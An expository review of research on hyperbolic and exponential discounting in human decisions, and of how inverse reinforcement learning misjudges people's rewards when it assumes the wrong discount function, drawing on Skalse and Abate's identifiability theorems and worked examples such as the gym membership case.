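The gap probably exists because people don't enjoy money at the moment they receive it. Someone can take 100 dollars today and spend it next month, or wait for 110 and live on savings in the meantime. The models are about when people feel pleasure or discomfort, so work and food should test them better. The Chinese students don't fit this explanation, since their plans for money shifted more than their plans for food. Perhaps students with little money spend it as soon as they get it.

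Selective reporting makes the size of present bias less certain. If researchers tend to publish estimates that show present bias, imprecise studies will report lower β than precise ones, and Imai and colleagues found signs of this pattern. Correcting for it by extrapolating to a perfectly precise study raised β to almost exactly 1 for both money and effort. Two other corrections left β for effort at 0.90 and 0.93. Only nine of the studies used effort, so its estimate depends heavily on the choice of correction. Cheung and colleagues' estimate for money already includes a correction, and they found no evidence of selective reporting for other rewards.

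Present bias also depends on how soon the "immediate" payment arrives. Among the money studies, Imai and colleagues found more present bias when people got this payment by the end of the session than when they got it later the same day. They also cite an experiment by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours removed much of the bias. A smooth hyperbola with an h of around 0.01 per day can't produce such a quick drop, because it falls by well under 1% in a few hours.

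### Other explanations of the same curve

A discount curve can flatten at long delays even if people have no special attraction to the present. The possible explanations make different predictions about whether people change their minds as the dates of both options approach, and whether the pattern should appear when nobody has to wait.

| Explanation | Change of mind as both dates approach? | Same pattern with no delay? |
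|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic preference | Yes | No |
| Unknown risk of losing the reward | No, if the person updates their estimate of the risk | No |
| Averaging over exponential discounters | No | No |
| Compressed sense of future time | Yes | No |
| Difficulty of valuing delayed payments | No | Yes |

### A risk of unknown size

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out how someone should discount a reward when they don't know how likely it is to disappear. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument.

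Let λ be the chance per day that the reward disappears, so that it survives D days with probability exp(−λD). Suppose the person thinks small risks are likelier than large ones and gives each λ the weight (1/h)·exp(−λ/h), which makes the average risk h. As in the analysis of the yen task, exponentials with these weights add up to a hyperbola, which here is the overall chance that the reward survives:

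∫ (1/h)·exp(−λ/h)·exp(−λD) dλ = (1/h)/(1/h + D) = 1/(1 + hD)

where the integral runs over every λ from zero upwards. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, gives the intuition. If a deal has survived for 80 months, it is probably a safe one, so it will probably last to 100 months too.

By the same reasoning, the person should worry less as time passes. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that after t days in which the reward hasn't disappeared, the average risk falls from h to h/(1 + ht). Take someone with an h of 0.2 per day who prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Thirty days later, if both offers still stand, their estimate of the risk has dropped from 20% a day to about 3%. The 110 dollars tomorrow is now worth about 107, so they still wait. The same person would take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow if a stranger first made the offer today.

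So Sozou's account can make sense of the different answers people give on one day, but it gives them no reason to abandon a plan. (Fedus and colleagues mention a later model by Dasgupta and Maskin, in which people are unsure when the reward will arrive, that does produce reversals.)

The risk also has to be large. Thaler's median respondent would have to see a one-in-four chance of never getting the 20 dollars. The risk of dying is too small to explain this. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those measured in people and animals, so most of the risk would have to come from broken promises.

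*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates Sozou's account into two testable claims. The first is that people's estimate of the chance of being paid falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that a delayed reward is worth its amount multiplied by that chance, with no further discount for disliking the wait. If the second claim were right, people who were certain of payment would not discount at all. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) told participants to assume that hypothetical payments carried no risk, but the participants' answers were still strongly hyperbolic.

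### Exponential discounters who look hyperbolic together

The same sum works if λ stands for a person's decay rate instead of a risk. Suppose two people discount exponentially, one by 10% a day and the other by 1%. The average of their curves falls by 5.5% a day at first, but by only about 1.6% a day after a month, because by then the impatient person's curve is close to zero and the patient person's curve makes up nearly all of what is left.

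If people discount at different constant rates, their average curve flattens with delay, even though none of them would choose differently if both rewards were moved a month further away. A researcher who fits one curve to everybody's answers could therefore find hyperbolic discounting in a group where nobody discounts hyperbolically. Fitting each person separately avoids the problem. When Patt and colleagues did this, the hyperbola still described most students reasonably well, and some form of it described most people in Zarr's study.

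A single person may also combine several discount rates. Fedus and colleagues describe a model by Kurth-Nelson and Redish in which many units each discount exponentially at their own rate and jointly select an action. They built a similar artificial agent that learned the value of each action at several exponential rates and combined them into an approximate hyperbola. If the weights on the rates stay fixed, this agent reverses its preferences, unlike someone who learns that a risk is small. Most of the volunteers in the 2006 yen task showed only one rate, so the evidence for such a mixture over seconds is weak.

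### Intervals that seem shorter than they are

People may also discount exponentially but misjudge time. If the difference between 12 and 13 months feels smaller than the difference between today and a month from now, later months will take less off a reward's value. Suppose a delay of D days feels like (1/c)·ln(1 + cD) days, where a larger c means more compression. Exponential discounting of the felt delay gives

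V = R·exp(−(k/c)·ln(1 + cD)) = R/(1 + cD)^(k/c)

which is an ordinary hyperbola when k equals c. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, describe experiments by Zauberman and colleagues (2009) in which people's ratings of how long future periods felt were compressed in roughly this way. They warn that such ratings can mislead. In their own demonstration, people rated "3 h and 50 min" as longer than other people rated "2 and a half days", presumably because each group had different periods in mind for comparison.

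Bröder and Krauß used a stricter test to study the date/delay effect, in which people discount less when a question gives the date of the later reward instead of the number of days until it. In each trial, participants had six seconds to judge which of two periods was shorter, such as "21 days" or the time until "January 29", and they tended to pick the one given as a date. On average, a period seemed 17% shorter as a date in the first experiment, with 140 people, and 7% shorter in the second, with 80. Bröder and Krauß trust the second figure more because the first experiment used too narrow a range of differences between the periods.

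A 7% bias would change an answer about money only slightly. With an h of 0.011 per day, 100 dollars in 80 days is worth about 53 dollars now, and shortening the delay by 7% raises that to about 55. It isn't yet clear whether the bias is large enough to explain the whole date/delay effect. But any effect of wording shows that the h a researcher measures depends partly on how they ask the question.

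In 2001 Daniel Read identified a different distortion, subadditive discounting, in which people discount more over two short intervals than over one long interval covering the same time. For example, someone might value 100 dollars in a year at 80 dollars now, 100 dollars in six months at 85 dollars now, and 100 dollars in a year at 85 dollars in six months. The last two answers together imply that 100 dollars in a year is worth only about 72 dollars now, not 80. No discount function, hyperbolic or otherwise, can fit all three answers, because the discounts for the two half-years would have to combine to give the discount for the whole year.

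A researcher who asked only the two questions that start from today would see value fall by 15% in the first six months and by 6% in the next six, and might conclude that this person discounts hyperbolically. But if the researcher asked directly about the second six months, value would again fall by 15%.

### Mistakes about what delay costs

Enke and colleagues propose that people find these questions hard and give answers that respond too little to the length of the delay. Suppose someone truly discounts by 4% a month, but each answer drifts a quarter of the way towards 50 dollars because they are unsure:

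| Delay | True value of $100 | Answer | Loss per month the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $96.0 | $84.5 | 15.5% |
| 12 months | $61.3 | $58.5 | 4.4% |
| 84 months | $3.2 | $14.9 | 2.2% |

This exponential discounter looks very impatient over a month and fairly patient over seven years. The drift in the table is only an illustration, but the researchers tested the general idea with questions that involved no delay. They asked people to value amounts such as 50 dollars "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time, and immediately paid some of them according to their answers. The correct value falls exponentially, so any hyperbolic pattern in the answers must be a mistake.

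The pattern was nearly the same in both sets of questions. In the questions about real delays, the annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the shrinking questions, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps, 86% as much. When the researchers fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the shrinking questions, they got a β of 0.85, although the true value was 1. Differences between people's discount rates can't explain this, because everyone had the same rate to apply. The estimate of 0.85 is lower than either pooled estimate for money, so a low β for money is not good evidence of present bias unless the design rules out such mistakes.

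The 500 people who did both tasks also tended to make similar errors in each (a correlation of 0.34). In a separate group, people repeated some questions and said how sure they were of their answers. In decisions where they were certain and consistent, the discount rate fell only a tenth as much as in the others. Subadditive discounting also appeared only when people were unsure, and it was just as strong in the shrinking questions. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who worried about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient, which suggests they didn't regard their first answers as firm preferences.

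The evidence is strong, but it may partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions. In both tasks, people worked down a list of amounts, from the full payment to two dollars, and marked where they would switch. Someone who was unsure and switched near the middle would produce the pattern in both tasks and contribute to the correlation. Patt and colleagues asked separate questions rather than using a list, but each series still began near the middle of the range. Repeating the shrinking task with single choices that start from different amounts would help test this explanation.

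Mistakes don't explain everything either. In some questions, Enke and colleagues delayed both payments by four to six months, keeping the gap between them the same. People's annual discount rate fell by three to four percentage points, whether the reward was hypothetical money or real food-delivery vouchers. In the shrinking task, the rate rose by about four points. People who were unsure showed no larger effect than people who were sure. This looks like real present bias, though it is much smaller than the shape of the curve would suggest.

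### Does patience over seconds carry over to years?

If a person discounted every kind of delay equally steeply, researchers could measure that steepness in a short task and use it to predict decisions about savings. Patt and colleagues tested whether people do by giving the same 44 students a second task. The students could see a photograph, such as a landscape or a wild animal, immediately but partly covered by black lines, or wait between one and 25 seconds to see all of it. Choosing the covered picture did not bring more pictures or end the session sooner, so students gained nothing from it except avoiding the wait.

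Students who waited longer for photographs were no more patient about hypothetical money. The correlation was −0.014, and the data were about three times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. With 44 people, though, a true correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction is compatible with this result.

Lukinova and colleagues (2019) argue that time preferences are stable across very different horizons. According to Patt and colleagues, people in that experiment also lived through short delays, but their reward was an amount of money shown on a screen, and their choices did correlate with their answers to hypothetical questions. Patt and colleagues suspect that the results depend on whether people can enjoy the reward immediately. An experiment in which a slot machine paid out real dollar coins fits this explanation less well, because it found no correlation either,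 even though people couldn't spend the coins in the laboratory.

Another possible reason is that choices about amounts on a screen and questions about money both require people to weigh numbers against delays. Two such tasks can correlate for reasons unrelated to patience, as the correlation of 0.34 between real delays and shrinking payments shows. A better test of stable time preferences would use the same kind of reward at both time scales and measure each person's errors in a task without delays.

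Patience doesn't even carry over well from one questionnaire to another. Story and colleagues report correlations of only 0.06 to 0.28 between discounting of health and of money, even after one researcher matched the outcomes by how much people valued them. Between 3% and 10% of people would rather have an illness sooner than later. It is therefore risky to apply an h estimated from questions about dollars to the same person's choices about exercise, or about a coin three seconds away.

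### Hurrying people, or making them wait

If mistakes produce much of the curve, hurrying people should make it more hyperbolic. Hurried people should look more impatient over short delays and more patient over long ones. A general increase in impatience would instead make them less willing to wait at every delay.

Enke and colleagues gave 302 people 25 seconds per list and wrote either the amounts or the dates as arithmetic, so that one year became three small calculations to add together. Average doubt about their answers rose from 22% to 35%, and their discounting became more hyperbolic. The effect of moving both payments into the future did not grow. We can't tell how much of the change came from the time limit, because everyone who had the limit also had the arithmetic. Enke and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including Ebert and Prelec (2007) and Imas and colleagues (2021), in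 which discounting changed with time pressure, mental load or the wording of the question.

Making people wait before they choose is different from making them wait for the reward. Augenblick delayed the reward by a few hours, which removed the option of having something immediately. A pause between seeing the options and choosing gives people time to think but leaves the immediate reward available once they decide. If the pause makes their answers more exponential, that would support the explanation based on mistakes, but if they still put extra weight on the immediate reward after thinking it over, haste can't be the reason.

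## What goes wrong when a learner assumes the wrong discount function?

How people discount delayed rewards varies with the task, the reward and even the wording of a question. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system must still assume some discount function, which will usually be at least slightly wrong. If the assumed function has the wrong shape, a consistent person can look erratic. If it has the right shape but the wrong steepness, the system can fit every choice perfectly and still misjudge what the person wants.

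### Running a behavioural model backwards

IRL describes a person's situation as one of a set of states, and the person picks an action in each state. In the yen task, a state might be "white needs two more steps and yellow needs six", and the actions are the two buttons. A transition function gives the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives how much the person values taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the person takes action a in state s.

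The discounted return of a series of steps is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward on the first step, R₁ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, which the quasi-hyperbolic model calls δ, corresponds to exponential discounting with k = −ln γ per step, so a γ of 0.99 means a loss of about 1% per step.

A behavioural model turns a reward function into a policy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three that IRL researchers use most. An optimal person always takes an action with the highest expected return. A Boltzmann-rational person follows the softmax rule, with expected return in place of the value V. A person who maximises causal entropy trades off return against the randomness of their actions, preferring more of both. In their standard forms, all three models use exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate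 (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most IRL work does the same, despite evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

IRL infers a person's reward function by inverting an assumed model, f, of how rewards produce behaviour. The person's true reward function, R*, produces behaviour through a process g, which may not match f. The learner (the IRL program) observes the policy π = g(R*) and looks for a reward function R_h such that f(R_h) = π. If f and g differ, the model is misspecified, and R_h is the reward function that would make someone who did behave according to f act like this person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that the learned reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own.

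Whether this matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts two reasons Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 for studying the problem: to model how people and animals learn, and to build programs that behave well in a particular setting. A program that only has to copy a good driver can use any reward function that reproduces the driving, but one meant to give people what they want needs something close to their actual reward function.

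### A curve with the wrong shape

Suppose a person picks a small reward after 2 seconds and a large one after 9 seconds equally often, and does the same when the delays are 4 and 11 seconds. To infer how much more the person values the large reward, the learner sets the two discounted values equal and solves for R_L/R_S. If the delays are D_S and D_L, this ratio is exp(k(D_L − D_S)) under exponential discounting. It is (1.5 + D_L)/(1.5 + D_S) under the hyperbola R/(1.5 + D), where 1.5 is the pause from the yen task.

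| Assumed rule | Ratio from 2 and 9 s | Ratio from 4 and 11 s |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, k = 0.1 per second | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exponential, k = 0.2 per second | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Exponential, k = 0.3 per second | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Hyperbola, R/(1.5 + D) | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The rewards are the same in both choices, so a learner that assumes the hyperbola has to treat the mismatch between 3.0 and 2.3 as random error, even though the person is perfectly consistent. If the learner had no other data, its best fit would be an inverse temperature θ of zero, which would mean that the person chooses at random and you could learn nothing from their choices about what they want. With more data from other delays, the learner would fit a compromise ratio and a θ that is too low.

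The same thing happens in reverse, when the person follows this hyperbola and the learner assumes exponential discounting. A person who values the large reward three times as much as the small one is indifferent between the small reward after 2 seconds and the large one after 9, and also between the small reward after 4 seconds and the large one after 15. An exponential learner with a k of 0.2 would infer a value ratio of 4.1 from the first pair of delays and 9.0 from the second.

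A mismatch like this is useful because it is evidence that the model is wrong. But it appears only if the learner has to give each reward the same value every time. Many IRL systems can give every combination of state and action its own value. Such a system could infer that the large reward is worth 3.0 small ones when the small one takes two seconds, and 2.3 when it takes four. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the softmax policy for some reward function. A learner with a flexible enough reward function will therefore never find a mismatch, and the error in its discount function will instead distort the preferences it infers.

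### A rate that is wrong

The three exponential learners in the table give estimates of the person's values that differ by a factor of four, yet each fits both choices exactly. These two choices therefore don't show which k is right.

The error also grows quickly with the gap between the delays. If the person's true k is 0.26 and the learner assumes 0.20, the learner underestimates the value of the large reward by about a third when the gap is seven seconds. When the gap is 30 seconds, its estimate is a sixth of the true value.

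### When time becomes cheaper

A learner can also fit a person's choices exactly in one situation and fail to predict them in the next. Suppose someone actually values time at 2 yen per second. Given a choice between 5 and 20 yen, they will wait up to 15/2 = 7.5 extra seconds for the 20. A learner that assumes exponential discounting and knows the value of the coins gets the same threshold with a discount rate of k = (ln 4)/7.5, or about 0.185 per second.

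Now the pause between trials gets longer, and time is worth only 1 yen per second. The person's threshold doubles to 15 seconds. The learner still predicts 7.5 seconds, because neither the coins nor its k has changed. In Bixter and Luhmann's experiment, people given a longer pause were more patient.

If the learner chose for this person, it would take the 5 yen whenever the gap was between 7.5 and 15 seconds. With a gap of ten seconds, the larger reward brings 15 more yen and takes time worth 10 yen, so choosing the smaller reward would lose the person 5 yen each time.

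Watching the new choices might not correct the learner. If it kept k at 0.185, it would have to conclude that the large reward was now worth 16 times as much as the small one, because exp(0.185 × 15) is 16. If it fitted k again, it would get 0.092 and conclude that the person had become more patient. But the person's taste for coins and attitude to waiting haven't changed, only the amount they could earn elsewhere. A learner that accounted for the earnings lost while waiting could have worked out the new threshold from the length of the pause.

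Failures like this defeat the main purpose of learning a reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) points out that researchers infer rewards instead of simply copying the person's policy because they don't know in advance where they will need to use the result.

### Shifting rewards in time

The exponential learners in the first example disagreed about how valuable a reward was. In longer tasks, a learner can also be wrong about when the person receives a reward, because it can move reward from one step to another without affecting its predictions. Potential shaping describes how. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define a new reward function by

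R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the first step this adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. On the second it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two Φ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, so in the end only −Φ(s₀) is left. That amount depends only on where the person started, so it can't affect their choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the difference in value between any two policies stays the same.

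Shaping that is harmless at one discount factor is not harmless at another, because shaping works like a loan. The person gets some extra reward now and gives up a larger amount later. They are indifferent to the loan exactly when its interest rate equals their own discount rate.

For a person who maximises causal entropy, there is a formula for every reward function that fits. With a weight of one on randomness, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as

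r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ·E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

where t is the time step, E is the average over possible next states, and ν is any function of time and state that is zero at the end. The person's behaviour determines only the first term. The discount factor appears only alongside ν, which the learner is free to choose. So whatever discount factor the learner assumes, it can find reward functions that fit the behaviour perfectly.

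Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a world of three states to show why assuming the wrong discount function matters. A person can go from the start to the end either directly or through a stopover. To add some numbers, suppose that going directly gives a reward of 10, and that the detour gives nothing on its first step and 12 on its second. If the person's discount factor γ is 0.90, the detour is worth 10.8 to them, so they prefer it.

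The learner assumes a γ of 0.89. To reproduce the person's choices, it needs rewards that make the detour worth 10.8 at that discount factor. All of these do:

| First step of detour | Second step of detour | Value at γ = 0.89 | Value at γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| 178 | −187.9 | 10.8 | 8.9 |
| −178 | 212.1 | 10.8 | 12.9 |

The first row is nearly right. But with the rewards in the second row, someone with the true γ would go straight, because 8.9 is less than 10. The second and third rows each differ from the first by 2, which is the error in γ (0.01) times the size of the loan (200). The loan can be any size, so even a tiny error in γ can reverse the preference.

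If the learner had assumed the correct γ, every reward function that fitted the person's behaviour would have ranked their options in the same order. The learner still couldn't have identified the person's own reward function, but it wouldn't have needed to in order to rank the options correctly in this world.

### No guarantee, however small the error

To generalise this, Skalse and Abate needed to measure how far apart two reward functions are. They reduce each function to its smallest equivalent version, which removes any shaping, then scale it to a standard size and compare the two. The distance is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

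One theorem states that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, a learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward function it infers and the true one. The theorem covers every behavioural model that shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones, in any environment where the person's actions affect what happens next. In the worst case, a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor may do no better than one that picks a reward function at random.

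In their 2023 paper, the same researchers proved that if the discount factor is wrong, the learned reward is not guaranteed to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. They presumed that a nearly correct factor would still lead to similar policies. The later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed either.

Assuming the wrong inverse temperature does much less damage. The softmax rule depends on θ multiplied by V, so a learner that assumes half the true θ can compensate by doubling every reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of error as a simple rescaling of the reward. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies.

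The theorem compares two exponential discounters, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether something similar holds for hyperbolic ones. No single γ matches a hyperbola at every delay, so a learner that assumes exponential discounting probably faces the same problem when it observes a hyperbolic discounter, but this is an inference. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a later paper by Skalse and Abate, studies how much behaviour can reveal about hyperbolic discounters' rewards.

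### What happens in typical cases

One pair of badly matched reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, but the theorem doesn't establish how often a learner would end up with such a pair. The misleading rows in the table explain a choice between 10 and 10.8 with rewards of nearly 200. A learner that prefers small or simple reward functions would choose the first row and be almost right.

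Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions can remove the problem. If a person gets reward from only one kind of step, for example, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But this works only if the person's true reward function is among those the learner allows. Someone who pays for a course now to earn more later has large costs and benefits that nearly cancel, and a learner that favours small costs and benefits could miss both.

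Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the gap between the assumed policy and the real one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the learned reward is at most a constant times that divergence. For two exponential discounters who follow a softmax policy, the divergence is in turn at most

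2|A|·R_max·|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. As the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, this limit shrinks to zero, and the error in the reward shrinks with it.

The limit can be very loose, though. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the limit is 500, while the divergence between always taking the same action and choosing among all five at random is only 1.6. So the formula supports the idea that better models lead to better inferences, but it doesn't show that an error of 0.01 in the discount factor is small enough.

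Hong and colleagues also simulated short-sighted people in three grid worlds. Each person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal worth more. The learner had to infer the goal's value but assumed too high a discount factor. Its error grew steadily as the person's behaviour moved away from the assumed model, with no sudden jumps.

These results don't contradict the theorem by Skalse and Abate, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best. In the grid worlds, the learner had to find only one unknown number and couldn't shift reward between steps. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between reward numbers. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any choice, while a reward function with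 very small values is close to its opposite.

A wrong model can also be worse than no inference at all. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases in 20 small random environments and had a learner infer which of 64 reward functions each person had. When the learner wrongly assumed the person was rational apart from random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid-world example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to affect their plans. The learner concludes that the larger reward can't be much better.

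An approximate model of the bias often avoided this. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed only random errors. Some of the simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others had a low discount factor. A learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other still did better than one that allowed for neither.

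Chan and colleagues' simulated hyperbolic discounters are less informative because, unlike real ones, they never reverse a preference. Chan and colleagues calculate value one step at a time. If an option will be worth V one step from now, and no reward arrives in the meantime, its value now is V/(1 + hV). Applying this rule for D steps turns a reward R into R/(1 + hRD). This is a hyperbola, but it is steeper for larger rewards, whereas people usually discount larger rewards less steeply. Each extra step of delay applies the same increasing function to both options' values, so the option that was worth more stays ahead, and the indifference line has a slope of 1. The results therefore can't show what happens when a learner observes someone who makes a plan and then abandons it.

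### When a discount factor that is too low helps

A learner can sometimes predict behaviour better with a deliberately wrong discount factor. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) simulated experts with a true discount factor of 0.99 in four kinds of grid world. They gave two standard IRL methods different amounts of data and tried 20 discount factors below 0.99. They counted the states where the learned policy's action differed from the expert's.

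The best discount factor was below the true one for both methods, in all four kinds of world, and with every amount of data. With limited data, the number of errors usually fell and then climbed sharply as the discount factor increased. The best discount factor was high with very little data, lower with a moderate amount, and then gradually higher again as the data increased further.

Xu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Write γ₀ for the expert's discount factor and γ̂ for the learner's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the return that the learned policy gives up is at most

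(2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²)·√(ln(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

Here N is the number of expert actions the learner has seen, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term is the error from too little data. It grows with γ̂ because a learner that looks further ahead can explain the same few actions in more ways, so it is more likely to overfit them. The second term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it is zero when γ̂ equals γ₀.

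The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, whose formula explains the trade-off but is too loose to show where the best value lies. With γ₀ at 0.99 and γ̂ at 0.90, the second term alone is 90 times R_max, close to the maximum possible loss of 100 times R_max. In their argument about the number of policies, Xu and colleagues say that only one can be optimal when γ̂ is zero, but this is true only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. A learner that can set the reward for every action can reproduce any expert who always acts the same way in a given state, by giving the highest reward to whatever the expert did there.

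However, these results are evidence about imitation. Xu and colleagues scored each policy by whether it matched the expert's actions, and the learner planned with its reward function and the same γ̂ that had produced it, so errors in the two could cancel. If someone planned with the learned reward function and the expert's true discount factor instead, the errors might not cancel, as in the detour example.

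The method also gives a misleading estimate of patience. Xu and colleagues recommend learning the discount factor along with the reward, choosing the value that best predicts held-out data. In their tests, that value was lower than the expert's own discount factor, so it would understate the expert's patience. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, also warn that more reward functions fit the same behaviour when the discount factor is unknown.

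With plenty of data, one of the two methods copied the expert well even at very low discount factors. Such a learner can succeed by rewarding each of the expert's moves for its own sake, without learning the expert's goal. If someone blocked the usual route, the expert would look for another way to the goal, but the learner would have no reason to.

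## Can wants and impatience be told apart from behaviour?

A person can turn down a later reward because they don't much want it or because they discount it heavily, and the choice looks the same either way. In the yen task, a volunteer who would wait at most 5.3 extra seconds to get 20 yen instead of 5 may have overvalued their time. But someone who valued time correctly would have the same limit if 20 yen were worth only about 2.8 times as much to them as 5 yen, rather than four times.

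Varying the delays to two rewards can't separate what an exponential discounter wants from how impatient they are, because doubling the discount rate k and squaring the ratio of the rewards' values leaves the indifference line in the same place. It can for a hyperbolic discounter, because the slope of the line gives the ratio of values and the intercept then gives the discount rate h. But this works only if the researcher knows the shape of the discount curve and each reward is worth the same on every trial. An IRL system that lets values differ from one state to another can fail to identify what the person wants even when given the exact discount function.

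### Three people at the gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate non-exponential discounting with a person outside a gym, who can buy a membership (a reward of −1) or go home (0). A member can exercise (−16), which brings a reward of 30 one step later, or go home (0). The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), a hyperbola with h = 1.

| Plan | Value before joining | Value to a member |
|---|---|---|
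| Join, exercise, enjoy the benefit | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Join, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Go home without joining | 0 | not available |

Before joining, the person thinks it best to join and exercise. Once they are a member, exercise is one step closer and going home looks better. What they do depends on how they deal with this change of mind. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. A naive person joins because they expect to exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they don't pay to join.

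With exponential discounting, all three would act alike, because the best plan would never change. With any other discount function, knowing the curve is not enough to predict what someone will do. A resolute person's choice can depend on when they made their plan. Offered 2 now or 3 one step later, they take the 2 if they are deciding for the first time, because 3/2 is less than 2. If they made their plan two steps in advance, they take the 3, because 3/4 is more than 2/3.

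Someone who only saw the sophisticated person walk home could explain that choice in other ways. An exponential discounter with a discount factor below about 0.59 would also go home. So would a perfectly patient person for whom the benefit was worth 15 instead of 30.

### What their choices leave open

Suppose a learner is given the discount function, the kind of person (out of the three), and unlimited data from that person, which is enough to determine the exact probability of every choice. People choose by the softmax rule with inverse temperature θ = 1. The last column gives other rewards that would produce exactly the same probabilities. These alternatives follow from Skalse and Abate's definitions, but their paper does not list them.

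| Person | Chance of joining | Chance that a member exercises | Other rewards that fit (joining, exercise, benefit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 73% | 27% | 1, −1, 0 |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% | −1, −1, 0 |
| Resolute | 73% | 88% | −1, 4, 0 |

(As printed, the paper's formula for the resolute person discounts later rewards but not the current one, which would send that person home from the gym. The table discounts both.)

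In every row, the alternative rewards are those of someone who gets nothing from being fit. The benefit of being fit comes after the last choice, so it affects behaviour only through earlier choices, and the learner can explain those by changing the value of joining or exercising.

This matters when the learner tries to help. With the true rewards and no discounting, the best plan is to join and exercise, which is worth 13. With the alternative rewards for the naive person, the best plan is to join and go home, and with those for the sophisticated person, it is to stay away from the gym. A learner that preferred small rewards would have been almost right in the earlier detour example, but it would be wrong here because the false rewards are smaller than the true ones.

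Some outside knowledge can help. If the learner knows that joining has a reward of −1, only the true pair of values for exercise and the benefit fits the naive person's behaviour. The naive person plans to exercise and then doesn't, which shows how they judge the same workout both in advance and when it is due. But knowing the reward for joining reveals nothing new about the sophisticated person, who never plans to exercise, or about the resolute person, who never changes their mind.

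Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. When a person discounts non-exponentially, a learner can't infer their reward function from their behaviour precisely enough to work out the best policy under a different discount function, even if the learner knows how the person discounts. In particular, the learner can't work out from a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour what that person should do if they discounted exponentially. More data doesn't help, because the theorems already assume the learner knows the person's policy perfectly.

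The theorems require every task to end within a fixed number of steps, because otherwise a steady reward would have infinite total value under hyperbolic discounting. One theorem covers any such task in which the person's actions affect which state comes next before the end, which includes nearly all of them. It requires the two discount functions to differ at the first step of delay. Another allows the first difference to come later, but it applies to a specially built task in which the person makes one choice and then has none for a while. For naive and sophisticated people, Skalse and Abate also describe exactly which reward functions fit the behaviour (these functions differ by a form of potential shaping). They have no such description for resolute people, whose choices can depend on the time since they made their plan.

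The learner can still predict what the person will do in the same task. It can also work out what is best by the person's own discount function, as long as it keeps the same assumption about how they handle changes of mind. If it switches that assumption, it may get this wrong even with the right discount function. For example, a resolute person would join and go home under the alternative rewards for the naive person, but would exercise under the true rewards.

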